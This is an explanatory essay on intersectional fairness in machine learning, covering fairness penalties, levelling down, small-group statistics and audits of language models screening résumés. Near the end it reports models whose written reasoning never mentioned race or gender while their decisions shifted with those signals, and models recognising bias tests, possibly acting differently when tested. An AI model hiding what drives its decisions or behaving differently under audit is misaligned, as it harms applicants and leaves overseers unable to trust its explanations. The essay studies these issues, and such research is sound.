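A simpler approach is to add a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that training minimises, usually a measure of prediction error. A number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Adding a penalty to steer training is called regularisation.

Foulds and colleagues added a penalty on ε when training neural networks to predict high income from the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census. The protected attributes were race, gender and nationality. They ran a second test on the COMPAS data, with race and gender as the protected attributes.

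| | Adult, ordinary | Adult, penalised | COMPAS, ordinary | COMPAS, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.9% | 81.1% | 70.0% | 68.6% |
| ε from predicted probabilities | 1.65 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| ε from final decisions | 2.12 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 0.21 |

The last two rows show different amounts of improvement for Adult. The largest ratio between groups fell from about 5.2 to 1.5 when measured on the network's probabilities, but only from about 8.3 to 5.0 when measured on its yes-or-no decisions. The penalty used the probabilities because training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, but people are affected by the decisions. On COMPAS, the improvement was large by either measure.

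Penalties on ε compare separate groups, so a continuous attribute such as age first has to be cut into bands. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, avoid this with a penalty based on distance covariance, which measures whether people who are far apart on the protected attributes also tend to be far apart in their predictions. Unlike ordinary correlation, it is zero only if the attributes and predictions are independent. The penalty also works for numerical predictions, such as insurance prices, and the finished model does not need the protected attributes as inputs. That is useful in the European Union, where insurers may not use gender to set prices.

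On the COMPAS data, Lee and colleagues first penalised only differences between white and non-white defendants. The gap between the two groups shrank, but differences by gender and among non-white groups remained. When they penalised dependence on gender and detailed ethnicity jointly, the average predicted risk became similar across all combinations of the two, but accuracy fell somewhat. They also applied the method to a large set of motor insurance claims.

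Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, penalise mutual information, which measures how much knowing a person's combination of attributes, A, reveals about the outcome, B:

I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) × log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

where the sum runs over every combination a and outcome b. If attributes and outcomes are independent, every logarithm is zero. B can be the decision itself, the decision among people who truly qualify, or whether the prediction was correct, so the same formula covers several fairness definitions. It also allows more than two outcomes.

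On Adult, with eight groups defined by race, sex and family relationship, the penalty reduced every difference in selection rates to at most 20 percentage points. This standard is lenient, since the employer with rates of 50% and 30% would also meet it. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to classify hair as blond, brown or black, with groups defined by sex and by whether the dataset labels the person "chubby". Mutual information fell by 96%, and accuracy fell by at most 9.1%. The method was weaker where data were scarce. When Monnier and colleagues tried to equalise treatment among the actual high earners in Adult, the estimates for non-white groups became less reliable.

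A single penalty requires someone to choose its weight, λ, in advance. *APFEx* (Mondal, Ansari and Das, 2025) instead treats accuracy and fairness as separate goals and searches for models in which neither can improve without the other getting worse. It reports fewer fairness violations with competitive accuracy on four datasets. Someone still has to choose among the resulting models, but they can see the trade-off before choosing.

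### Levelling down

Monnier and colleagues also ran an older method on Adult with 20 groups. At half its maximum strength, it nearly eliminated the differences in selection rates and was 76.0% accurate. But about three-quarters of the people in Adult are low earners, so a program that labeled everyone a low earner would be about 75% accurate and have no differences in selection rates. The older method may have done little more than label almost everyone a low earner.

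*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for reaching equality partly by making better-served groups worse off without benefiting the others. The employer could achieve parity by selecting 50% of Black women, or by selecting only 30% of every group. The weighted gap and ε would be zero in both cases, but the second would not benefit Black women. Likewise, the British police software could reach equal false match rates by wrongly matching white men as often as it does Black women.

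The risk is greater with many groups. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) considers a model whose performance is 0.50 for the worst-off group and 0.60 for the best-off. Another model that scored 0.55 and 0.75 would be better for both groups, but the first would rate better on differential fairness because its two figures are closer together. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect that a group has been made worse off. With 32 groups of equal size, a 10-point drop in the best-off group's performance lowers the average by only 0.3 points.

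Foulds and colleagues' results on Adult allow a rough check for this. The penalty lowered their network's F1 score from 0.602 to 0.470. This score is twice the number of correctly identified high earners, divided by that doubled number plus the number of errors. Combined with the accuracy figures, the drop implies that the share of all people correctly identified as high earners fell from about 12% to about 8%, so the penalised network recognised roughly 30% fewer high earners. These totals don't show which groups lost, but if a "high earner" label helps someone rent a home, the gain in equality came with a substantial loss of that benefit.

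The levelling-down objection applies only when a better-off group's loss helps nobody. It is strongest for medical diagnosis or face recognition, where a correct result for one person does not prevent a correct result for another. If the employer has a fixed number of jobs, however, Black women can get more of them only if others get fewer, and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* accepts that such a trade-off can be justified.

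One alternative is minimax fairness, which minimises the error rate of the worst-served group instead of the difference between groups. By this standard, making a better-served group worse off improves a system only if it helps the worst-served group. The idea resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. Němeček and colleagues also appeal to Rawls, but their method limits gaps between groups, so it does not rule out closing those gaps by simply making better-served groups worse off.

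Minimax judges a system only by its worst group's error rate. If one group's photographs are so poor that no software can get below a 20% error rate on them, a system with 20% errors for everyone scores as well as one with 2% errors for everyone else. A sensible version would therefore also minimise the second-worst group's errors, then the third's. When there are many groups, the one with the highest measured error rate is likely to be a small group with an unlucky sample, so training may concentrate on noise. Minimax also permits large gaps between groups, which some people will find unacceptable even when closing them would help nobody.

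For the employer with a fixed number of jobs, minimax and parity lead to the same answer. It can fill 45 places for every 100 applicants, so it maximizes the lowest selection rate by selecting 45% of each group.

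## Small groups and the choice of which groups to test

Selection rates are imprecise when groups are small. If ten Black women applied and three were selected, their 30% selection rate is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Auditors who test combinations of attributes often face this problem because each attribute they add divides the same people into smaller groups.

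With n yes-or-no attributes, there are 2ⁿ combinations, and many attributes have more than two values. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a modest European example with three yes-or-no attributes, one three-valued attribute, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. That makes 2³ × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups, excluding age. A test set of 50,000 people would have about 19 people per group on average.

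Real groups also vary widely in size. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 American hospital patients with diabetes. Of the 2,689 women in it, 620 are over 80, and 6 of those are Hispanic. Of the 32 groups defined by race, age band and sex, eight have fewer than ten people and nearly half have fewer than 25. Auditors tend to drop such groups or merge them into "other", so the results table leaves out the combinations most likely to go unnoticed.

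### How far off a measured rate can be

If a system is right about a share m of the n people in a group, the usual one-sided 95% margin of error is

1.64 × √(m(1 − m) / n).

At a measured accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points for a group of 30 people and 2.4 points for a group of 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

The formula fails for the smallest groups. If the system is right about both members of a group of two, m is 1 and the margin is zero, which wrongly implies that the system is always right about such people. An exact calculation shows only that its accuracy for them is probably above 22%.

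Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who tests at the 5% level has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm for each group that the system treats fairly. Across 32 such groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%, if the tests are independent. Across 2,592, the auditor should expect about 130 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction limits false alarms by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. For 2,592 tests, this raises the multiplier in the margin from 1.64 to about 4.1, and the margin for the group of 30 grows to 34 points. Himmelreich and colleagues offer this correction for independent groups and leave overlapping ones aside. It also works for overlapping groups, but is stricter than necessary.

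### Why the largest gap is usually an overestimate

Many fairness metrics, including ε and the largest weighted gap, summarise a system by its most extreme groups. Suppose a system is 80% accurate for each of 32 groups, and an auditor tests 25 people from each. The best and worst measured accuracies will differ by about 32 percentage points on average, by chance alone.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six such summaries in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* and found that all of them overstate the true differences. The error grows as the same number of people are divided into more groups, so a system can look less fair by language than by age merely because the data contain 40 languages but only 15 age bands.

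Lum and colleagues correct the variance of the groups' results for sampling noise. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance, which an auditor can estimate and subtract. Analysts often calculate an interval for the result by bootstrapping, which means redrawing samples from their own data many times. This adds a second source of noise, so Lum and colleagues subtract a larger amount. They simulated 100 equally served groups of 50 people, so the true variance was zero. None of the ordinary 95% intervals contained zero, but 99.7% of those corrected for both sources of noise did.

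They then trained a classifier on the Adult income data and compared the share of actual high earners it recognised in each racial and age group. The ordinary intervals indicated real differences by race and by age. The corrected intervals included zero, but the data are also compatible with substantial differences. Variance can also fail to reveal a single badly treated group, because one such group among 40 barely raises it.

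The largest gap also doesn't show which group is at the bottom. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022), Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky tried five fairness methods on income predictions for Black and white men and women. One method cut the largest gap in true positive rates from 13.9 percentage points to 2.8, but the group with the fewest high earners still consistently ranked below the group with the most. If many employers or lenders use systems with the same small gap, the same group loses out each time.

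### Three requirements for a fairness metric

Kearns and colleagues dealt with noisy estimates for small groups by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues think this gives up too much, and they set out three requirements for any intersectional fairness metric.

At a minimum, justice requires that the standard be no lower for some groups than for others, particularly for groups with a history of discrimination. Weighting the gap by group size fails this requirement, because the system can treat a group one-tenth the size of another ten times worse before reaching the same limit.

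Consistent conceptualization requires a metric to apply one idea of fairness throughout. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that a different metric fails this requirement because it permits severe discrimination as long as few people are affected. They don't explicitly assess the weighted gap, but as a measure of equality it seems to fail for the same reason, since a 15-point gap counts heavily for a large group and hardly at all for a small one. The weighted gap is consistent as a count of people. The employer's weighted gap of 0.0375 for Black women means that, out of 1,000 applicants, it selected about 38 fewer Black women than it would have at the average rate. This count is useful, but it doesn't measure what most people mean by treating groups equally.

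The last requirement is incentive compatibility, which means that a metric should not reward people for avoiding data or for making predictions they know to be wrong. Himmelreich and colleagues imagine a system that is 85% accurate overall but 15% accurate for one group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collects more data on the group until it makes up 20%, the weighted gap rises to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. (The paper mistakenly gives 0.014.) With any limit between these two values, the system passes before the data collection and fails afterwards, although the system itself has not changed. The example holds overall accuracy at 85%, but in practice it would fall as the group's share rose. The second gap would then be about 0.11, and the same problem would remain.

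They also checked this on real datasets, training models on growing amounts of data. A small group's weighted gap usually rose when they added records only from that group, but stayed level or fell when they enlarged the whole dataset in proportion.

A simple repair is to take a group's weight from a census instead of from the test data, since Kearns and colleagues defined the weight as the group's share of the population. Collecting more records on a group would then not change its weight. A small group would still have a small weight, so the repair does not help with minimal justice. It also does not prevent levelling down by deliberate mistakes.

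### Who has to prove what

Himmelreich and colleagues propose replacing equality with sufficiency. They would set a minimum accuracy, c, for every group, so a system could pass with 76% for one group and 99% for another. They offer two tests, which place the burden of proof differently.

The "optimist" presumes that a system is fair and fails it only if some group's measured accuracy plus the margin of error is still below c. Critics therefore have to prove unfairness. The "pessimist" presumes that the system is unfair and passes it only if every group's accuracy minus the margin is above c, which puts the burden on the developer. For a group with a measured accuracy of 70%, the results are:

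| People tested | Plausible range | Optimist, c = 65% | Pessimist, c = 65% | Optimist, c = 75% | Pessimist, c = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 56–84% | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 1,000 | 67.6–72.4% | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

With 30 people, the presumption decides the outcome. With 1,000, the evidence does.

According to Himmelreich and colleagues, both tests meet minimal justice because the threshold c is the same for everyone. The optimist's test meets it only formally, because smaller groups can pass with lower measured accuracy. If c is 70%, a group of 30 passes with a measured accuracy of 57%, while a group of 1,000 needs almost 68%.

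The pessimist's test has the opposite drawback. Even if the hospital's system were right about all six Hispanic women over 80, that would establish an accuracy of only about 61%. Establishing 90% takes a group of at least 29 people and no mistakes, so no system could pass at that level on the hospital sample. However, the pessimist does not need to correct for testing many groups. A system that is not accurate enough for one group can pass overall only if it passes that group's test, and the chance of that is at most about 5% however many other groups there are.

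Himmelreich and colleagues also tested whether the optimist's test might reward developers for collecting little data, since critics would then have less evidence of unfairness. They trained models on 18 fairness datasets, using between 10% and 100% of the records from the group that determined the score. Both the optimist's and the pessimist's scores tended to rise with more data, so the researchers concluded that the optimist's test did not discourage data collection on these datasets.

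This is weak reassurance, because the extra records went into training and improved the models. An auditor who collects more test data on a finished system only narrows the margin, which tends to lower the optimist's score. The accuracy figures also came partly from records used in training, so some of the improvement may be memorisation. Some groups were also too small for the formula to work. One group of a single person got a pessimist's score of −0.11, although accuracy cannot be negative.

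Whether to presume that a tool is fair depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Presuming fairness is harmless for a tool that suggests films. But if a tool sends police to someone's door, it seems reasonable to make the seller prove that it works for each group and pay to recruit enough people for the tests.

### Borrowing information from related groups

Statisticians can learn more about a small group by also using data on similar people. Results for Hispanic women in their seventies, for example, are probably informative about Hispanic women in their eighties.

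Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, applied Bayesian models to the Adult data, in which the smallest combination of gender, nationality and race has five people. Their preferred model first predicts a group's rate from its attributes taken separately. It then lets the group's estimated rate differ from that prediction, by more if the group has more data. The result is a range of plausible values for ε, not just a single figure.

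They tested the models by measuring ε on 1% of the data and comparing the result with estimates from the full data. On Adult, raw counts were off by 2.1 on average and the preferred model by 0.34. On COMPAS, raw counts were off by 0.54 and the preferred model by 0.39. Another Bayesian model did much worse than raw counts on COMPAS, so the choice of model matters. The benchmark was the median of all the models' full-data estimates, so the test measures how stable the estimates are more than how accurate they are.

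Herlihy and colleagues use a similar idea, structured regression, which models a group's error rate, or any other measure, as a baseline plus adjustments for race, age, sex, medical history and the specific combination. A penalty on large adjustments removes those that the data do not support. With no penalty, the method returns the raw rates, and with a very heavy one it gives every group the same rate. The software sets the penalty between these extremes by testing which value best predicts data set aside for this purpose.

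Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth, then drew samples of 5,000 to see how close each method came. Structured regression was much more accurate than raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. A rival Bayesian method had even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often. The gain from structured regression is limited, since narrowing an interval by 20% is equivalent to having about 1.6 times as many people. A group of six women would be measured about as precisely as a group of nine or ten. For false negative rates, the intervals remained so wide that the researchers warned against reading them as evidence of equal performance.

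Borrowing from other groups also assumes that people at an intersection resemble those who share only some of their attributes, an assumption Crenshaw argued courts could not take for granted. In the Gender Shades audit, Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women. Adding the separate effects of skin type and gender would have predicted only 5.9%. The audit included enough darker-skinned women for the data to outweigh any such prediction. If it had included only six, a model that borrows could have pulled the estimate far towards 5.9% and hidden the problem.

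Wang and colleagues tested the assumption. They trained models on equal numbers of people from one group at a time, then scored each model on Black women by the chance that it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one. The training group hardly mattered for predicting income. For predicting long commutes, models trained on Black women scored 67%, compared with 64% for those trained on Black men, 63% for white women and 59% for white men. Training on a mix of Black men and white women did not quite close that gap, though the results were noisy. On a third task, predicting public health coverage, the mix did almost as well as training on Black women. Developers therefore need data on the small group to check, for each task, whether borrowing from other groups is safe.

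### Tests that adapt to group size

Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a fixed limit, such as a 10-point gap in selection rates, leads to false alarms in small groups and missed disparities in large ones. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) instead test whether the gap between a group and everyone else could be due to chance. If the group and everyone else each have at least 30 acceptances and 30 rejections, they calculate a range for the gap with a standard large-sample formula. Otherwise they simulate many pairs of rates compatible with the data and find the range that contains 95% of the gaps. Either way, they report a violation if the range excludes zero.

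They also calculated how large a group must be for the test to be useful. If a system rejects half of all applicants, the test finds a violation in a group of ten only if at least nine are rejected. If the system rejects 90%, the group must have at least 35 members, even if all of them are rejected, because 35 straight rejections have about a 2.5% chance of happening without discrimination. So the scarcer an opportunity is, the harder it is to show that a small group has been denied it.

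Ferrara and colleagues randomly split the COMPAS and Adult data into training and test sets 20 times. For one small COMPAS group, the 10-point limit indicated a violation in about half of the splits, while their test gave the same result in all of them. For one large Adult group, their test detected a gap that the 10-point limit missed. They also found that no single limit on the weighted gap separated violations from non-violations. Because their own test defined the violations, this finding shows that the two methods disagree but doesn't show that the weighted gap is wrong.

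A yes-or-no test does not measure how bad a violation is. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a measure called significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. A 15-point gap with an interval of 5 to 25 points has an excess of 5, while the same gap with an interval of −3 to 33 has an excess of zero. The paper also introduces SAFER, a training method that penalises a gap mainly when there is good evidence for it.

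The paper compares methods at settings that at least halved the average excess in true positive rates. SAFER had the lowest prediction error on all five datasets, by a clear margin on Adult (0.383 against 0.411 for the next best) but barely on German Credit (0.535 against 0.536). German Credit had almost no statistically significant gaps. When the researchers made SAFER penalise gaps regardless of the statistical evidence for them, its error there rose from about 0.53 to 0.69, the same as a model that gives everyone a 50% chance.

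However, the paper concedes that a real disparity in a small group may never become significant, in which case SAFER does little to reduce it. Like the optimist, significance tests put the burden of proof on whoever claims a disparity. They protect small groups less than large ones, much like the weighted gap, and a developer can avoid bad results by not collecting data. Unlike the weighted gap, though, they depend on how many people in the group are tested rather than on the group's share of the population, so an auditor can fix the problem by testing more of them.

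### Merging and splitting categories

The number of groups depends on the categories people choose. Critics sometimes object that subdivision has no natural stopping point before the individual. Wang and colleagues treat where to stop as a practical question and give different advice for training a system and for testing it.

One study trained six algorithms on census data about Asian and Pacific Islander people in California. It treated them as one group, as two groups, or as more than ten, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Japanese, but always measured fairness across the finest groups. Training on the finest labels did not always produce the smallest gaps. For commuting times, Kearns and colleagues' method trained with two groups did best, with a largest gap of 3 points in true positive rates. Models can overfit small groups, and some groups may be similar enough to benefit from merging.

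"Other" is harder because the label doesn't show what its members may have in common. In the 2000 US census, 97% of people who chose "other" as their race also identified as Hispanic. Wang and colleagues compared three approaches: keeping "other" as a separate group, assigning each member to the race of the most similar person in the data, and leaving the group out of training. Keeping it separate often worked best for predicting employment, but no approach was consistently best for income. They also warn against letting software reassign people, since it could put someone who identifies as non-binary into a gender they reject.

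Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using experiments and knowledge of the setting to choose categories for training, but testing on the finest categories available and reporting error bars and results for the larger groups as well. This is sensible, but their own study of Asian and Pacific Islander people included only groups with at least 300 members. Anyone who follows the advice must still decide how to handle smaller groups.

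### Missing and guessed demographic data

Many organisations don't know the race or disability status of the people they assess, so some auditors guess from names, addresses or photographs. Suppose a system is wrong about 30% of Black women and 5% of everyone else, and a fifth of the people an auditor labels as Black women are not Black women. If the labelling mistakes are random, the measured error rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%, which understates the problem. If the auditor mostly overlooks Black women whom the system treats well, the measured rate can be too high. Guessing a combination of attributes is harder than guessing one. If guesses are right 85% of the time for race and 95% for sex, and the mistakes are independent, both are right only about 81% of the time.

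Auditors can weight each record by the probability that the person belongs to a group, instead of assigning a definite label. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that the results are still biased if the probabilities are inaccurate. It extends earlier work on average outcomes to measures such as false positive and false negative rates, and identifies two quantities that determine the size of the bias. An auditor who can put limits on those quantities can report a range of possible disparities, rather than a single figure that hides the uncertainty.

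Asking people directly avoids the guesswork but reduces their privacy. Sorting people into the 2,592 European groups would require recording who is Roma and who is attracted to the same sex, which some people have good reason to keep from an employer or the police. People in small groups are also easy to identify. A report that a hospital's system wrongly denied extra care to all six Hispanic women over 80 would reveal this about each woman to anyone who knew she was in the sample. Wang and colleagues favour collecting more labels where important ones are missing, with privacy in mind. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that protecting a good fairness score is a bad reason not to collect more labels, but they do not argue that auditors should always collect more.

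One compromise is to test on volunteers who agree to give their demographic details, as the National Physical Laboratory did for police face recognition. Nobody else has to disclose theirs, but the laboratory's test included 60 Black women, too few to divide further by age.

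## Audits of hiring models, language models and medical imaging

An auditor who invents the applicants needs no one's demographic details and can create as many members of a small group as the test requires. Economists have long tested human employers this way, sending out résumés with the same schooling and work history under different names, some common among white people and some among Black people, and counting the replies. Apart from chance, any gap must come from the names. Gao, Jiang and Yan recount the best-known results in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks from employers in Boston and Chicago. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

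The same test works on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which employers can use to score résumés. The test suits intersectional questions because a first name usually signals both sex and race.

A name can suggest social class or foreign origin as well as race, and the test cannot separate these. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues asked the models for each applicant's race and gender to check whether the names conveyed them as intended. Match rates were mostly above 90%. But the models could also infer race and gender accurately after the researchers removed names and pronouns. A model that ignores names would therefore pass the test but could still penalise applicants for a college or phrasing more common in one group.

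### Two audits in which Black men came last

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A recruiter can use one to rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. Wilson and Caliskan audited three models built on the open language model Mistral-7B, using 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They put 20 first names from each of four groups on the résumés, always with the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a white American. They took the 10% of résumés closest to each job description and tested whether the groups were equally represented.

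Three models and nine occupations make 27 tests for each comparison. The table shows how many of them favoured each group.

| Comparison | Favoured the first | Favoured the second | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| White women and white men | 7 | 5 | 15 |

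These are counts of significant differences, so they do not show how large the differences were. The 27 tests are also not fully independent, because they reuse the same names and one model is a further-trained version of another.

When Wilson and Caliskan pooled the races, the software favoured male names in 14 tests and female names in only 3, although it favoured female names more often within each race. Both results are possible because the top 10% of a mixed pool can include very different shares of each group. But an employer who saw only the pooled result would conclude that the software favoured men, and would miss that it usually ranked Black men below Black women.

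The results depended heavily on how common the names were. To mirror the American population, Wilson and Caliskan had chosen white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. When they switched to equally common white names, the models favored Black names in 14 of the 27 race tests and white names in only 6. Much of the apparent preference for white applicants may therefore be a preference for common names. Such a preference would still hurt applicants with rare names, but it is weaker evidence that the models respond to race. Rarity does not explain why Black women did better than Black men, because the two groups' names were about equally common. The comparison with equally common names tested race and gender only separately, so it leaves open whether Black men would still have come last.

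In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew education, experience and skills at random from real-world distributions, so the four groups were equally qualified on average. They also calculated each group's chance of scoring at least 80, which about 35% of all applicants did.

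| Group | Average score compared with white men | Chance of reaching 80 compared with white men |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 points | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.223 points | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.303 points | −1.4 percentage points |

GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average difference of only a third of a point out of 100 can mean that a few applicants scored five points lower and missed the cut-off.

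A test for race alone would have found only a small gap. Black applicants scored an average of 0.074 points below white applicants, which was not significant at the 5% level. That average combines a penalty of 0.303 points for Black men relative to white men and an advantage of 0.156 points for Black women over white women. The separate effects of being Black and being a woman would add up to −0.080 points for Black women, but they actually scored 0.459 points higher than that.

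The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. The researchers' summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models favoured women. It is less clear about Black men, reporting in one place that "most models" scored them below white men and in another that all five did. It gives group scores only for GPT-3.5.

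Both audits contradict the rule that each additional marginalised identity makes treatment worse, since Black women would then have come last. Bauer and colleagues had already rejected that rule as an interpretation of intersectionality, and Wilson and Caliskan point out that research on human employers also finds Black men at a particular disadvantage. An and colleagues suggest two possible causes but tested neither: stereotypes about Black men in the training text, and developers' attempts to correct for bias, which helped some groups more than others.

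Black men do not fare distinctly worse in every test, however. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job seekers and rated their interest in advertisements from 1 to 10. When the wording was subtly exclusionary, Black personas gave the lowest ratings of any racial group, at 6.80 for women and 6.78 for men. The study found no sign of an interaction between race and gender. This result does not directly contradict the other two, because rating one's own interest in a job is a different task from judging an applicant.

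### Audits that favoured women and Black applicants

Gaebler and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, including résumés and transcripts of video interviews. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders, and had eight language models rate them from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. For GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidance or swapped the racially diverse school district for a mostly white one.

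Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that the bias measured in a hiring test could depend on how realistic the test was. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, language models treated Black and white applicants almost equally. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12%, always in favour of Black applicants and women. The description from Meta's careers page mentioned diversity, but removing those phrases hardly changed the gap.

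Karvonen and Marks found that asking three commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap, but the gap returned when the models were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. A manager reading these explanations would not notice the problem.

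Karvonen and Marks then edited the internal workings of four open models. They compared the numbers a model computes when it processes texts about Black and white people, and used the average difference as a "race direction". They found a gender direction the same way. As the model processed a résumé, they shifted its internal state to the midpoint along both directions, which reduced the gaps to less than 2.5% in every setting they tried. They did not study intersectional bias. Because the race direction is an average over men and women, the edit could leave a response specific to Black men.

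### Why the audits disagree

Differences between models explain only part of the conflict, because three teams tested GPT-3.5 and got three different answers.

| Audit | Material | What the model had to give | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Invented résumés for entry-level jobs | A score from 0 to 100 | Favoured women, penalised Black men |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Real applications from teachers | A summary, then a rating from 1 to 5 | Favoured women and racial minorities |
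| Gao and colleagues | Invented profiles for real job postings | "Yes" or "no" | Favoured men and white applicants |

The teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but their tasks also differed in ways that could matter. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the model approved 91% of applicants, so the test mainly compared who was rejected. In An and colleagues' audit, a score of 80 picked out roughly the top third. A model could treat groups differently among weak applicants but not among strong ones, or the reverse.

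Gao and colleagues tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles. GPT-3.5, the only one from 2023, accepted white applicants 2.1 percentage points more often than Black applicants. None of the 13 models released since significantly favoured white applicants. Seven favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points, and these differences remained significant after a correction for testing many models. Of the 12 newer models tested for gender, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier test of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all favoured women.

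Gao and colleagues attribute the change to post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour. Gaebler and colleagues suspect the same in the published version of their audit, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025). The timing fits this explanation, but neither team compared a model before and after post-training.

These audits provide little evidence on whether Black men fare worst, because all three report results for race and gender separately. A small overall preference for Black applicants could combine a large preference for Black women with a penalty for Black men. Gao and colleagues created profiles for all four combinations of race and gender and had the models judge them, so they already had the data to calculate a rate for each.

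### The newest models

The most careful recent test found hardly any demographic gaps. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five recent models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and two that anyone can download, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. The models rated, approved or ranked applications for jobs, credit and urgent medical care that were identical except for the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of all applications, and the rates for Black and white applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points.

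A null result means little if the test could not have detected a real gap, so Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to some of the data, and their analysis reliably recovered the larger ones. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants as large as the biggest one in an earlier study of charitable aid, but they could not rule out a penalty that large in lending or medical triage.

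The researchers also nearly reported a false gap. In a side test of different wordings, applications with Black names seemed to receive ratings 0.32 points lower. Those names happened to be on weaker applications, and the gap disappeared once the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, which is the comparison that paired résumés are supposed to ensure.

The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places in a group of four, which was larger than any demographic effect on ranking, though not by a statistically clear margin. Older models had a far stronger position bias. When GPT-4o-mini chose between a man and a woman in *Fragile preferences*, it picked the woman 54.8% of the time and the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. If an audit always listed the white applicant first, position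 bias would look like racial bias or conceal it.

Models can also recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the requests they had received earlier and asked what the requests were for. The models called the request a bias test 89% of the time when all four applications were identical except for the names, but 2% of the time when the applications also differed in quality. The models ranked the applications equally when only the names differed, but they did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties do not prove that they were hiding a preference.

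This audit and the one by Karvonen and Marks tested different conditions, so neither refutes the other. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts and mostly switched off the models' reasoning, while Karvonen and Marks found the largest gaps after adding company details. Newer models may have improved, or the short prompts may have missed a problem that employers would run into. Vohra and Ravikiran also report race and gender separately. They used only five names for each combination of the two, which would make it hard to say much about Black men in particular.

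Categories other than American racial ones, such as caste, also matter in hiring. According to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), one study in India found that models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, while another changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect of caste, gender or region.

### Decisions about real applicants

Tests with invented applicants cannot show what happens to real ones. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions, all screened by one company, pymetrics. Its software scores how applicants play online games, and its developers tried to remove bias from every model they built.

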